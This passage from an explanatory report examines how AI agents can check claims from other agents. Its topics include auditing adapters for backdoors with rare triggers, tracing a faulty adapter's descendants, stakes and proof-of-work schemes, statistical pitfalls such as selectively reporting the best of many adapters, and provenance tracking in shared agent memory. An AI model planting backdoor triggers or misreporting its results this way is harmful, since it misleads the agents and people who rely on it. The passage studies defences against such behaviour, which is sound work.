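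The agents stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Agents that saw only the base model or recorded games never found either habit. This is good evidence that an agent can discover an unexpected behaviour without knowing what to look for.

But the adapted models showed these habits in 85–87% of games, whereas a backdoor may appear only after a phrase that the attacker invented. Even if the trigger occurred naturally in one invoice in 10,000, an agent that compared the two models on 500 invoices would have only about a 5% chance of seeing it.

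An agent can also write a convincing description without learning much from the adapter. In the same game, Swadha and colleagues used agents' descriptions as instructions for the base model. The model won 58% of games with instructions from agents that had studied the real adapter and 52% with instructions from agents that had studied an adapter for another task, a difference within the margin of error. The agents could work out from the game itself most of what a good player does. So if an agent reports that A's adapter finds totals and dates on invoices, B should check whether the agent would write the same report about a different adapter.

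Swadha and colleagues learned less from reading the weights without running the model. One program could match all 37 test adapters to the right skill documents from a list of 237, which could help B check whether an adapter matches its label. But a model trained to turn weights into text conveyed only about one bit of the document's content. Another text-writing model, which ran the adapted model, recovered 90–93% of the instructions at the highest rank when the adapter had been trained to recite its document. It recovered 1–2% when the adapter had learned only from example answers, as A's adapter did.

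The habits did leave traces inside the running model. Swadha and colleagues compared its activations with and without each adapter, then subtracted what the household adapters had in common. In one layer, the word "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with that habit, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. However, they picked the layer after seeing the results and already knew which word to look for.

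B should still run such an inspection because it could reveal that the adapter always rounds totals or misreads a date format, though it would give B little assurance about rare triggers.

### Withdrawing a faulty adapter's descendants

Suppose B discovers after all that A's adapter changes account numbers whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. By then, other agents may have built on it. A *lineage graph* records which items derive from which others:

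```
base model M
├── A's adapter (trained on supplier S's invoices)
│   ├── B's merged model (M plus A's adapter)
│   │   ├── C's quantised copy
│   │   └·· E's model (trained on the merged model's answers)
│   └── D's adapter (A's adapter with further training)
├── F's adapter (trained on supplier S's invoices)
└── G's adapter (trained on other data)
```

B first needs to find out where the fault entered. Knowing the phrase makes this much easier than the original search. B can put the phrase into an invoice and test M alone. If M reads the account number correctly, the fault probably came from A's training or data. B can then test F's adapter, which shares only the base model and the supplier with A's. If F's adapter has the same fault, supplier S is the likely source.

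| Where the fault entered | Withdraw until tested | Can probably stay in use |
|---|---|---|
| Base model M | M and everything built on it | Nothing in this graph |
| Supplier S's invoices | The items from A, B, C, D, E and F | M and G's adapter |
| A's own training | The items from A, B, C, D and E | M and the adapters from F and G |
| B's merging step | The items from B, C and E | M and the adapters from A, D, F and G |

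Without the graph, the owners would have to suspect every model that uses M, or stop using A's original file but keep using the rest. Cisco similarly says that companies may be unable to tell whether a problem comes from a model, its parent or their own fine-tuning. A descendant doesn't always inherit a fault, since further training can weaken or remove it. Its owner can test the model with the phrase before deciding whether to retrain or delete it.

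Signed lineage statements are the simplest source for such a graph, but the weights can fill some gaps. If B published its merged model without mentioning A, anyone with M could subtract M's weights to recover A's product UV, apart from rounding. D's adapter should also still resemble A's, but high similarity alone wouldn't prove that D had copied A. Swadha and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between adapters for different skills that came from the same generating program, so the comparison needs a suitable baseline.

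Some developers merge several models at once. The result is roughly a weighted sum of the parents,

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + α₃*x*₃,

where *y* and the *x*s are weights sampled from the same positions in each model, and the αs add up to 1. Bin Adil and Aamir solve for the αs that fit best. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they got 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still wouldn't certify that the model was a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The calculation also works only if the tester includes the right parents in the list of candidates.

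Bin Adil and Aamir have published an inferred family tree of 55 models with 116 links. Such a tree could include B's merged model and C's copy, but it couldn't show that E had trained on the merged model's answers. If E started from a different base model, its model's weights would have no visible connection to A's adapter, though the model might still have learned to change account numbers. Unless E recorded where its training answers came from, nobody would know to test its model for this.

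## Does a costly proof make a claim more credible?

The evidence in a zero-knowledge proof of A's training comes from the mathematics. If A spends days of GPU time on the proof, B has no more reason to believe it than if A had made it in a second. The computation is overhead that everyone would like to reduce.

In other schemes, A shows that it is serious by solving a puzzle that has no other purpose or by putting money at risk. B treats the effort or risk itself as evidence, so reducing it would defeat the purpose. If someone found a way to solve the puzzles a thousand times faster, B would have to demand puzzles a thousand times harder.

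### From junk email to Bitcoin

*Proof of work* is evidence that someone spent computing effort. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Dwork and Naor about junk email, which proposed that senders compute a moderately hard function for every message. This would hardly affect someone writing to ten people, but a sender with ten million recipients would need a lot of computers.

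In 1997, Adam Back proposed a simple version called Hashcash. Adapted to agents, it would work like this:

1. B sends A a random string, so that A can't start early.
2. A joins the string, its message and a number, and hashes the result.
3. A keeps changing the number until the hash begins with, say, 20 zeros in binary.
4. B computes one hash to check the answer.

Each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so A needs about a million tries on average. Every extra zero doubles A's work, but B still computes only one hash.

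Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle to maintain a ledger. Computers called miners collect transactions into a block and look for a number that gives the block a low enough hash. The first to find one adds the block and receives new coins. The system adjusts the difficulty so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes (Pass, 2026, *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*).

These puzzles limit how many messages anyone can send, and they make Sybil identities take computing work to create. If B required an hour of computing for each recommendation of A's adapter, A would need ten hours of computing to fake ten recommendations. A might still do it if the adapter earned more than the computing cost. Bitcoin doesn't count identities. A miner's chance of adding the next block depends on its computing power, so dividing one computer's power among a thousand names doesn't improve the overall chance.

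Proof of work also helps establish the order of events. Bitcoin's blocks form a hash chain, so anyone changing an old block has to redo its puzzle and all the later ones, faster than the other miners add new blocks. The order is reliable as long as honest miners control most of the computing power. It could show which of two buyers A promised a deposit to first.

Solving a puzzle can't settle whether agent A's claim is true. If A's adapter gets 62% of invoices right, A can attach a solved puzzle to the claim "62%" or to the claim "92%". The hashes look equally random, so A needs about a million tries either way. A harder puzzle would take more tries for the true claim as well as the false one.

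### When a cost separates honest senders from liars

The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when a costly action can reveal information about the person who takes it, using education as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree may take less effort for able people. The degree could then identify able applicants, even if it taught them nothing, as long as the higher wage it brought was worth the effort for them but not for others.

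For claims between agents, the cost must therefore be lower than an honest sender's gain and higher than a dishonest sender's gain. Suppose A gains 10 if B believes its claim:

| Cost to an honest A | Cost to a dishonest A | Honest A's profit | Dishonest A's profit | Who sends the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | Both |
| 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | −2 | Only an honest A |

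In the top row, A gains by lying, and B learns nothing from A's payment. Raising the cost to 12 deters both the liar and the honest sender. B has a reason to believe the claim only in the bottom row.

Hash puzzles belong in the top two rows because they are no harder for liars. A zero-knowledge proof is an extreme case of the bottom row. An honest A needs some GPU time, while a dishonest A would need an impractical amount of computing to prove a false statement. The proof's credibility depends on this difference, so B could trust it just as much if an honest A needed no computing at all.

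### How large a stake has to be

A *stake* is money that A forfeits if someone shows that it cheated. An honest A gets its money back, so lying is more expensive than honesty.

Suppose a lie gains *g* if nobody catches it, and A forfeits a stake *S* if someone does, which happens with probability *p*. On average, A gains (1 − *p*)*g* and loses *pS*, so lying doesn't pay if

*S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

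For a gain of 100, the stake has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of catching the lie | Minimum stake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 400 |
| 5% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |

A 5% chance isn't unusually low. Someone has to examine the claim, recognise the error and convince whoever holds the money. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 50% and 20%, the chance of all three is 5%. At 5%, the stake would have to exceed 950,000 if A could redirect a payment of 50,000, and few sellers of invoice tools could afford that.

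Large stakes also deter honest agents if the referee makes mistakes. With a stake of 1,900 and a 1% chance of a wrongful verdict, an honest A expects to lose 19 per claim. If an honest claim earns only 10, A won't make it.

A smart contract could hold the stake and pay it out automatically, but it would need outside information about whether A's adapter scored 62%. Blockchain developers call a service that supplies such information an *oracle*. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Likewise, the contract could verify which tester reported the score, but the payout would still depend on the tester being right.

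### A protocol for bonded claims

In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a general system of stakes, which they call bonds. An agent that takes on a task posts a bond and publishes its result with supporting evidence. As in the optimistic schemes for training, the result stands unless someone challenges it in time. Challengers also post a bond, and verifiers, who have bonds at risk too, decide who is right. Others can challenge the verifiers' verdict.

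Shi and Joo, who work at the company developing the protocol, require the bond to exceed the cost of a challenge divided by the estimated probability of an error. If testing A's adapter costs 20 and a challenger estimates a 10% chance that the claim is false, the bond must exceed 200 for a challenge to be worth making on average.

But this rule leaves out what A gains by lying. Suppose the bond is 250, a successful lie gains A 10,000, and challengers catch 90% of lies. On average, each lie gains A 1,000 and loses it 225 in bond, for a net gain of 775. The bond would have to exceed 1,111 to deter lying.

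A bond that deters lying also gives challengers less reason to look for errors. If the estimated probability of an error falls to 0.1%, the same test is worthwhile only with a bond above 20,000. Shi and Joo recognise this problem and suggest paying some agents to investigate even when they don't expect a profit.

The protocol also needs someone who can find an error and demonstrate it, and Shi and Joo restrict it to tasks where this is practical. A's claim of 62% qualifies if the challenger has labelled invoices. The claim that the adapter has no hidden behaviour fits poorly, because the attacker may be the only one who knows the trigger. If the chance of catching the lie is 0.01%, deterring A from a gain of 100 requires a stake of almost a million. Shi and Joo expect smarter AI to make errors easier and cheaper to find, but it could also help A hide them.

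### Making it unprofitable to skip training

*Incentive-secure* proof of learning has a narrower goal that is easier to achieve, which is to make cheating unprofitable even if some forgeries would pass. Zhao, Chen and colleagues designed such a scheme in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), after others had shown how to forge the original training logs.

The protocol sets the order of A's data by assigning a random seed, which leaves a forger little or no tolerance to exploit. After each stage, A posts a hash of the weights. Verifiers then pick some stages at random and repeat them.

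Suppose A gets 200 for training that costs 100. If A does all the work, its profit is 100. If it fakes half the stages, it saves 50, but a single random check has a 50% chance of catching it, and then it loses the reward. Its expected reward falls to 100 and its expected profit to 50. A doesn't need to put down a deposit here, because the reward is already at stake.

This works only if the verifiers actually check. If A has no reason to cheat, they can save money by approving everything without checking. But once nobody checks, A can cheat without being caught. Economists and computer scientists call this the *Verifier's Dilemma*. Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can make honesty stable for both sides if verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and checking has a cost.

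Their solution is to give verifiers *flags* to find. These are randomly chosen stages that A trains with one of two alternative seeds, and A commits to a secret list of them. Flags are as good for the model as other stages, but a verifier has to repeat a stage to identify its seed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 20% of the stages were flags.

A verifier earns one unit for each flag it identifies correctly and loses two for each wrong report. Among 50 stages, it should find about ten flags and earn ten units, from which it pays for its computing. If it reports all 50 as normal without checking them, it loses about 20 units. Guessing between the two alternative seeds also loses money, since a guess is right only half the time.

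Five verifiers check the same stages, and at least three must agree. This withstands two colluding verifiers, but not one party that controls three of the five through Sybil identities.

Zhao and colleagues trained two small image classifiers for 1,000 stages. Each of five verifiers checked 50 stages, which took 6.1% of the training time, or about 30% for all five. That is much less than repeating the training, though these models are tiny compared with A's.

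The scheme is designed for a prover that wants its reward with as little work as possible. Zhao and colleagues leave provers that profit from a wrong model to future research. If A gained 100 from corrupting one of the 1,000 stages, 50 checks would include that stage only 5% of the time. A would be deterred only if it stood to lose more than 1,900 if caught.

### Useful work

Zhao and colleagues cite a figure of about 120 terawatt-hours a year for the electricity used by Bitcoin's puzzles, comparable to the consumption of a medium-sized country. Dwork and Naor had already wished for a puzzle whose solution served some other purpose, which a *proof of useful work* is meant to provide. Ball and colleagues proposed an early version in 2017, but it required so much extra computing that they later withdrew their claim that it was useful.

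Komargodski and colleagues built theirs on matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in AI. Suppose a miner wants to multiply two matrices, X and Y:

1. The miner hashes X and Y together with a fresh public seed, and uses the result to generate two matrices of random noise, N₁ and N₂.
2. It computes (X + N₁)(Y + N₂) block by block.
3. It hashes the intermediate results. If a hash is low enough, the miner wins the right to add a block to the ledger.
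4. It subtracts the effect of the noise and is left with XY.

The noise has to be easy to remove, or the miner would have to do several large matrix multiplications to get one useful answer. Komargodski and colleagues therefore make each noise matrix the product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion scalar multiplications. Multiplying one of them by a thin matrix of width 64 takes about 1 billion, and removing the noise requires only a few steps of that size.

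Thin matrices create a shortcut, because a miner could set X and Y to zero, leaving only the noise, and get the final product with little computation. Hashing the intermediate results is meant to close this shortcut, since the miner then needs every partial sum. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that nobody can compute these sums much faster than an honest miner does, but they haven't proved it.

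If the conjecture is right, a valid proof shows that the miner did about the stated amount of multiplication after the seed became public. It doesn't show that anyone wanted the answer, because the miner chooses X and Y, and matrices full of zeros count as much as the weights of a language model.

### What miners do with the freedom to choose

A blockchain called Pearl has used this method since April 2026. Weinstein, one of the method's inventors, is chief executive of the company behind Pearl, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*.

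For *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) wrote a mining program that multiplied random matrices instead of doing AI work. A mining pool, which combines the work of many miners, accepted 44 of its proofs. Pearl checks the range of the numbers, the hashes and the arithmetic, but not where the matrices came from. Testing whether the numbers look realistic wouldn't help much, because Basu could imitate the rough distribution of a model's weights with almost no effort.

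Basu also claims, on weaker evidence, that the entire network, equivalent to about 320,000 GPUs, produces no useful AI computation. He looked at one pool with about 21% of the network's computing power, and searched the leading mining program for text associated with AI software. He found none, and the program used too little memory to hold a large model. Many miners probably multiply random numbers, but this doesn't establish that all of them do. Together AI, a cloud company, sells access to a language model at a discount of more than 25%, offset by Pearl tokens. Basu argues that this work happens separately from the mining network. But if Together AI earns the tokens with the same calculations that answer its customers, some of Pearl's work is useful.

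Supporters' case doesn't depend on every miner doing useful work. Pass, who wrote his paper while consulting for Pearl, imagines that one GPU-hour of combined work yields 0.77 hours' worth of AI answers and 0.77 hours' worth of mining, or 1.54 in total. If the token is popular enough, mining rewards make AI services cheaper. He also answers the objection that attackers could pay for an attack by selling their useful output. In his model, competition lowers the price of that output, so an attack still costs an amount tied to the mining reward. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) examines a drawback of cheaper AI services, which is that customers may buy so much more that total electricity use rises.

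In Pass's model, work is useful if customers will pay for it, which is a reasonable economic definition. But B needs to know whether A's adapter is any good, and A's training involves the same multiplications either way. A miner could have earned the same tokens for training Zhang and Qi's harmful Python monitoring adapter as for training a good one.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish *proof of computation*, which shows that A did the training, from *proof of performance*, which shows that the model reaches a certain accuracy on a test. The effort behind each block in a blockchain has to be predictable. This favours proof of computation, because nobody can say in advance how much training it will take to reach 62% on invoices, or whether it is possible at all. But B isn't running a blockchain, and the model's accuracy matters far more to B than the effort spent training it.

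### Cost as a filter among strangers

A costly proof is most useful before B has tested anything. Suppose B takes two minutes to test an adapter, and any agent on the internet can send it one. An attacker could keep B busy all day with 720 worthless adapters that take almost no computing to generate. If B required ten minutes of computing with each offer, an honest A offering one adapter would need ten minutes on one computer, while the attacker would need five computers running around the clock.

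The puzzle can also improve the average quality of the offers if B tests every adapter it receives. Suppose good adapters pass B's test 80% of the time, bad ones pass 5% of the time, and a sale is worth 10. A good adapter then brings in 8 on average and a bad one 0.5. If the puzzle costs 2, an honest sender gains 6 on average and a dishonest one loses 1.5. The puzzle costs both senders the same, but B's test gives them different expected gains, which is enough to satisfy Spence's condition. Without the test, the top row of the table would apply to both.

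Proof of work suits anonymous agents because a newcomer can do it without a bank account, a reputation or anyone's permission. But it is not entirely fair, because some computers are much better at it. Basu's program for Pearl's puzzle ran about 490 times as fast on a data-centre GPU as on an Apple M2 chip, while renting the GPU cost about 20 times as much. The same work would therefore cost the M2's user more than 20 times as much. Better software for the M2 might narrow this gap, but a professional spammer would probably still pay less per message than an honest agent on a laptop.

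B could ask for a small deposit instead and return it if the adapter passes the test. This wastes no electricity, and most honest senders get their money back. But if B keeps the deposits of those who fail, it can make money by failing good adapters. B has no such incentive with a puzzle, because it gains nothing from the computing A does to solve it.

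## How can an agent check what another agent says it has learned?

When an offer gets past B's filter, B still has to find out whether the claim attached to it is true. Marchal and colleagues list falsifiability among the properties that would justify trust in an agent, so others must be able to show when it is wrong. How B could show this depends on the claim:

| A's claim | How B can check it | What B still doesn't know |
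|---|---|---|
| My program always puts payments in order of due date | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what B thinks it means |
| This training recipe gives a lower error | Run the recipe again | Whether it works on other data or larger models |
| This adapter raises accuracy from 60% to 62% | Test the model with and without it | How it does on different invoices |
| No rule of this kind does much better than mine | Ask for an interactive proof, if one exists for such rules | Whether another kind of rule would do better |
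| Supplier S has a new bank account | Trace the statement to its source | Whether the source is right |

### Proofs that a machine can check

Checking a result can take much less work than finding it. If agent A says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, agent B can check this with one multiplication. If A found the factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in order, it needed 23 divisions.

Formal proofs make theorems checkable in a similar way. A writes the proof in a language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps. A may have tried thousands of approaches, but the kernel only has to check the one that worked. B can run the kernel without trusting A or understanding the argument.

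B does have to read the statement that A proved. Suppose A proves that the output of its payment program is always in order of due date. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the statement should also require the output to contain the same payments as the input. The kernel accepts A's proof despite the omission, because it is a correct proof of the weaker statement. B also has to read any assumptions A has added and the definitions, since "due date" could mean the date on the invoice or the last day for a discount. This is usually far less reading than the proof.

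Results that aren't theorems can also come with a checker. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose published results each include the solution, a program that verifies it, and hashes of the files. Running the agent again would produce different proposals, but anyone can check the published solution without doing so. B would have to read the verifying program as carefully as it reads a theorem's statement.

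### Results that B can run again

A's 62% depends on what invoices look like, so A can't prove it like a theorem. Claims like this need an experiment, which is easiest to check if it is short and B can repeat it.

In the project autoresearch@home, which began in March 2026, agents on volunteers' computers run experiments like this to find better ways to train a small language model. Each run lasts five minutes. The project's maker, posting as austinbaggio (2026), explains in *Autoresearch_at_home* that an agent reads the current best result, changes the training program, runs it and publishes the outcome. If the new model predicts text held back from training better than the previous best, the changed program becomes the starting point for every other agent.

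Anyone with the program, the data and a suitable GPU can repeat a run in five minutes. B is only checking whether the recipe gives the stated score, so small differences in the weights don't matter. Replaying A's training is a different check, which tests whether a particular file came from a particular run. A slower GPU will usually give a worse score because it gets through fewer training steps in five minutes.

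Scores also vary by chance. *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents*, a second-hand summary by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports that one agent in the project repeated a run with 100 random seeds and found a spread of about 0.002 bits per byte, the project's measure of error. It concludes that many of the claimed improvements may be noise. If the 0.002 is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0028. Running the old and new recipes ten times each and comparing the averages would reduce that to 0.0009 and take 100 minutes.

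Other projects require repeated runs before they accept a record. The AI company Prime Intellect has agents compete to reach an average error below 3.28 in as few training steps as possible, and the average must pass a statistical significance test. Counting steps instead of minutes makes GPU speed matter less. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that measures how much scores vary between random seeds. It then retests the agent's best result on new seeds and credits an improvement only if it is large compared with that variation.

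### How many invoices B needs

B can test A's adapter on its own invoices, but a gain of two points is hard to detect. Suppose B tests the base model on one random set of invoices and the adapted model on another. B wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of invoices for each model is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

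The 1.96 comes from the 5% (counting errors in both directions) and the 0.84 from the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.60 and *p*₂ = 0.62, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4756 / 0.0004, or about 9,300 invoices per model. With 500 per model, B would detect a real two-point gain only about 10% of the time. Larger gains take far fewer invoices to detect, about 350 per model if A claimed 70% instead of 62%.

B needs fewer invoices if both models read the same ones, because it can ignore those that both get right or both get wrong. If the adapter corrects the base model's readings on 5% of invoices and introduces errors on 3%, accuracy rises by two percentage points and B needs about 1,600 invoices. If it corrects 11% and introduces errors on 9%, the gain is the same, but B needs about 3,900.

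A's totals of 300 and 310 out of 500 therefore don't show how many readings the adapter corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected ten and spoiled none, luck is an unlikely explanation, because ten changes would all go the same way by chance only 0.2% of the time. If it corrected 25 and spoiled 15, chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more, in either direction, about 15% of the time. A should send B the result for each invoice, along with the invoices if it is allowed to share them.

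### The best of forty attempts

These calculations assume that A tested only one adapter. Suppose A trained 40, none of which is any better than the base model. Each changes the result on 8% of the 500 invoices, and each change is as likely to be a correction as a mistake. A typical adapter's score will differ from the base model's by a little over one point. If the changes are independent, the best of the 40 will beat the base model by 2.7 points on average, and there is about a 94% chance that at least one will show a gain of two points or more.

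If A reports only the best adapter, its figures can be accurate and B can reproduce them on the same 500 invoices, but the gain will disappear on new ones. B should therefore test the adapter on invoices that A didn't use to choose it. If B can't do this, it should at least ask how many adapters A tried. With 40 attempts, a cautious B would require a result that chance produces only 0.125% of the time (5% divided by 40). A could still understate the number of attempts, but registering the planned attempts in a ledger beforehand would make this harder.

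The problem grows when agents can easily run many experiments. The summary of autoresearch@home reports over 2,300 experiments in four days. If none of them had changed anything, and 0.002 is the standard deviation, the luckiest run would have beaten its true score by about 0.007. The summary reports a gain of the same size from halving the batch size and doubling the number of steps. That gain may well be real, but B would want to see it repeated.

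*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends reporting the budget with the results, since the same model produces more and stronger results with a larger budget. Bespoke Labs scores research agents on a hidden test. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was trying to make a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. At one point, the submission with the best visible score did worse on the hidden test than an earlier submission.

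### Showing that a rule is close to the best

B may also want to know whether a much better rule than A's is available. A test on labelled data measures the error of A's rule, but not how much lower the error of another rule could be. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff began the study of this problem in 2021. In their setting, an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that a rule's error is close to the lowest in a stated class of rules. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) defines the aim as letting the verifier use fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn such a rule by itself.

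Checking that a learned rule is close to the best possible is easy if a perfect rule exists. Suppose each of 10,000 suppliers always quotes prices either with tax or without it, and A has a table of which supplier does which. Since a perfect table would have no errors, any table with an error below 1% is within one percentage point of the best. B can check A's table on 300 random invoices, because a table that was wrong for 1% of invoices or more would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. B would need about 39,000 labelled invoices to build an equally good table itself, assuming that all suppliers send the same number of invoices and B guesses for suppliers it hasn't seen.

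When no rule is perfect, B can't tell from an error of 10% alone whether A's rule is close to the best possible. Suppose A uses only the amount of an invoice to predict whether it needs a manager's approval, and predicts that it does from €5,000 upwards. A tells B that 5% of all invoices are below €5,000 but need approval, and another 5% are at or above €5,000 but don't. A higher cut-off would still be wrong about all the small invoices that need approval, and a lower one would still be wrong about all the large invoices that don't. So every cut-off has an error of at least 5%, and the error of A's rule is at most twice the lowest possible. B can check this by estimating the two percentages from a sample, without trying other cut-offs.

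B could find a good single cut-off itself from a modest number of invoices. A prover helps more when a rule has many parts, such as a separate cut-off for each supplier. But the 2021 paper also proves that for some classes of rule, verifying takes as many examples as learning. The theory covers precisely defined classes, and B has no comparable way to show that A's adapter reads invoices at least as well as any other.

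### Sending the correction instead of the weights

Some lessons are simple enough to write down, so the receiver doesn't need the sender's weights. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) gives the example of a standard for spacecraft electronics that allows a transistor rated at 90 volts to operate at up to 72 volts, or less if radiation tests show a lower limit. A test of one such part under certain conditions found no destructive failures up to 65 volts, but found some slightly above that.

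Under O'Hare's scheme, a company with private test records like these submits a short declaration, such as "for this part, under these conditions, reject anything above 65 volts." The company's software searches a small set of permitted declarations. It proposes a declaration only if that declaration corrects so many more of the company's records than it spoils that noise is unlikely to explain the difference, even allowing for the number of declarations tried. A neutral body then uses the declaration to compute the changes to a shared neural network. It never accepts weights from the company, so the company can't hide anything in them.

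In a test on synthetic data with 30 records per company, the corrected rule was right 96.6% of the time and the original 91.7%. The test suited the method, because O'Hare drew the correct answers from the same set of permitted declarations. He also concedes that a plain table of exceptions would make the same decisions as the network in this case. A couldn't send its adapter this way, because nobody knows how to write down what the adapter's 8.4 million numbers encode about invoices. But if A has found that one supplier prints the date in American order, it should send B that finding as a sentence instead of sending an adapter.

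### Facts about the outside world

If agent A tells agent B that supplier S has changed its bank account, B can't check the claim by rerunning a computation, but it can ask where A got the information. If A forwards a message with S's signature, B can check that S's key signed it, though S may have made a mistake or someone may have stolen its key. If A read about the change on a web page, B can look at the page, which may be wrong.

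*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) separates several properties that agents' memory systems tend to merge. A statement may be false even if an agent has stored it, authenticated its author, and found that it meets the agent's rules for evidence. A statement may also be true without recorded support. If B finds no record of a new account for S, it should answer that it doesn't know, not that the account is unchanged.

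### How claims change as agents repeat them

A claim gets harder to trace as it passes through other agents. A might write that its adapter got 310 of 500 English invoices right, compared with 300 without it. C summarises this as "improves invoice reading", and D tells B that the adapter is "recommended for invoices". B can't tell from this how large the gain was, that the invoices were in English, or that the figures came from the seller.

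Cao and Dou (2026) measured this kind of change in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each one through five small language models, with each model writing a summary for the next. In some runs, the models also received a record of the claim's source, evidence, history and unsupported status.

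| Chain of agents | Same meaning after one agent | Same meaning after five | Unsupported share of the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model throughout, text only | 75% | 63% | 31% |
| Five different models, text only | 94% | 31% | 59% |
| One model throughout, with the record | 98% | 97% | 2% |

Much of the damage in the mixed chain happened when Mistral 7B, the fourth model, rewrote the claims, and the share that kept their original meaning fell from 79% to 42%. Cao and Dou always used the same order, so a different mix might do better or worse. They also asked for "verified" summaries without giving the models anything to verify the claims with, which may have encouraged additions.

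The improvement with the record is large, but the record contained the claim in a separate field, so the models may have copied it. Copying would be fine in practice, but it suggests that ordinary software should carry the claim and its record, with no model rewriting either. The models reproduced the record correctly only 84–94% of the time at each stage. If these errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 60% of records would still be correct after all five stages.

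A summary can be false even when its citation is correct. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gives the example of a user who said he was learning to draw, loved expressing himself through writing, and was frustrated with his new phone. The agent's memory recorded that he had taken up drawing to express himself and was sometimes frustrated with his progress. Each part has a basis in the conversation, but the agent connected the parts wrongly. In another case, the cited passages passed a provenance check, but a review of the whole history showed that they didn't support the memory's meaning.

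### When copies look like agreement

Ten notes praising A's adapter in a shared memory may all come from one message by A. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested how well different rules for admitting claims handle this problem. Teams of six agents shared a memory for six rounds and could copy or reword what they found there. A separate agent then answered questions about fictional facts using only that memory. If the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the answering agent repeated the claim 97–99% of the time.

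One kind of rule merged near-identical sources and then required a claim to have two independent sources. It admitted 12–31% of the false claims but only 5–13% of the true ones. Many true claims have just one source, so such a rule can leave a memory nearly empty without making it reliable.

The rule that worked best admitted only claims from sources labelled as authoritative. With this rule, the answering agent gave false answers 6–9% of the time, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that left it enough information to answer. However, the rule requires someone to assign the labels, and no rule reliably kept out false claims across exact copies, paraphrases, and paraphrases labelled as authoritative.

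Removing duplicates didn't help much either. Mem0, an existing memory program, absorbed 86% of the admitted claims from agents based on Llama. In most cases, it merged a false claim into another already there, which made the memory shorter but no more accurate.

### Records that survive rewriting

A paraphrase can hide its source from a program that compares texts, so the software has to record the source when the agent writes the paraphrase. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, give every item tags for the channel, person and device it came from. When an agent writes something new, the software attaches the tags of everything the agent had in view:

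tags(new text) = tags(*x*₁) ∪ tags(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ tags(*x*ₙ)

Rewording can therefore add tags but never remove them. If an untrusted source contributed to an important action, such as sending a message, the software blocks it until the owner approves that exact action.

The drawback is that tags accumulate. After an agent reads one page by a stranger, everything it writes while the page is in view carries the stranger's tag, including sentences unrelated to the page. An owner who gets too many approval requests may start approving them without looking. Maloyan and Namiot released a prototype that covers five of the ten points where the software needs to intervene, with 42 tests of the code. They left measuring how well it stops attacks to later work.

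He and Yu's design labels each statement by its role, such as an observation, someone else's report, or a guess by the model. A guess can't later become an observation, however often the agent stores and retrieves it. Two statements count as independent only if they trace back to entirely different sources, so ten paraphrases of A's message would count as one piece of support. He and Yu tested the design on 24 cases they wrote themselves. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and let through the five supported ones. A simpler rule that only checked source tags released 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. The cases came as structured data, so the test doesn't show whether the software could extract claims correctly from ordinary text.

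An anonymous disclosure, *Distributed Ledger-Based Provenance Tracking and Verification for Multi-Agent AI Knowledge Systems* (2026), proposes keeping such records on a blockchain. Each claim links to the claims it derives from, and agents that check a claim add signed results, for example after making a test call to a tool. If someone withdraws a claim, the system follows the links, warns agents about everything that depends on it, and schedules new checks. The disclosure's abstract describes the design but reports no tests.

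Withdrawing a claim shouldn't always mean withdrawing everything that was based on it. In *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), a claim can have several alternative justifications, each with its own sources. If B has stored "the adapter gains two points" based on A's logs and, separately, on its own test on 1,600 invoices, the claim can survive the discovery that A invented the logs. It can't survive if its only other support is C's summary of those logs.

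All of these designs depend on agents recording where their information came from. They don't detect Sybil identities, whose signed recommendations would appear in the records as separate original sources. He and Yu note that authenticating a source doesn't show that it is independent. B would have to find out who runs the agents, or ignore the recommendations and test the adapter.

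## Who evaluates the work, and why should the evaluator be trusted?

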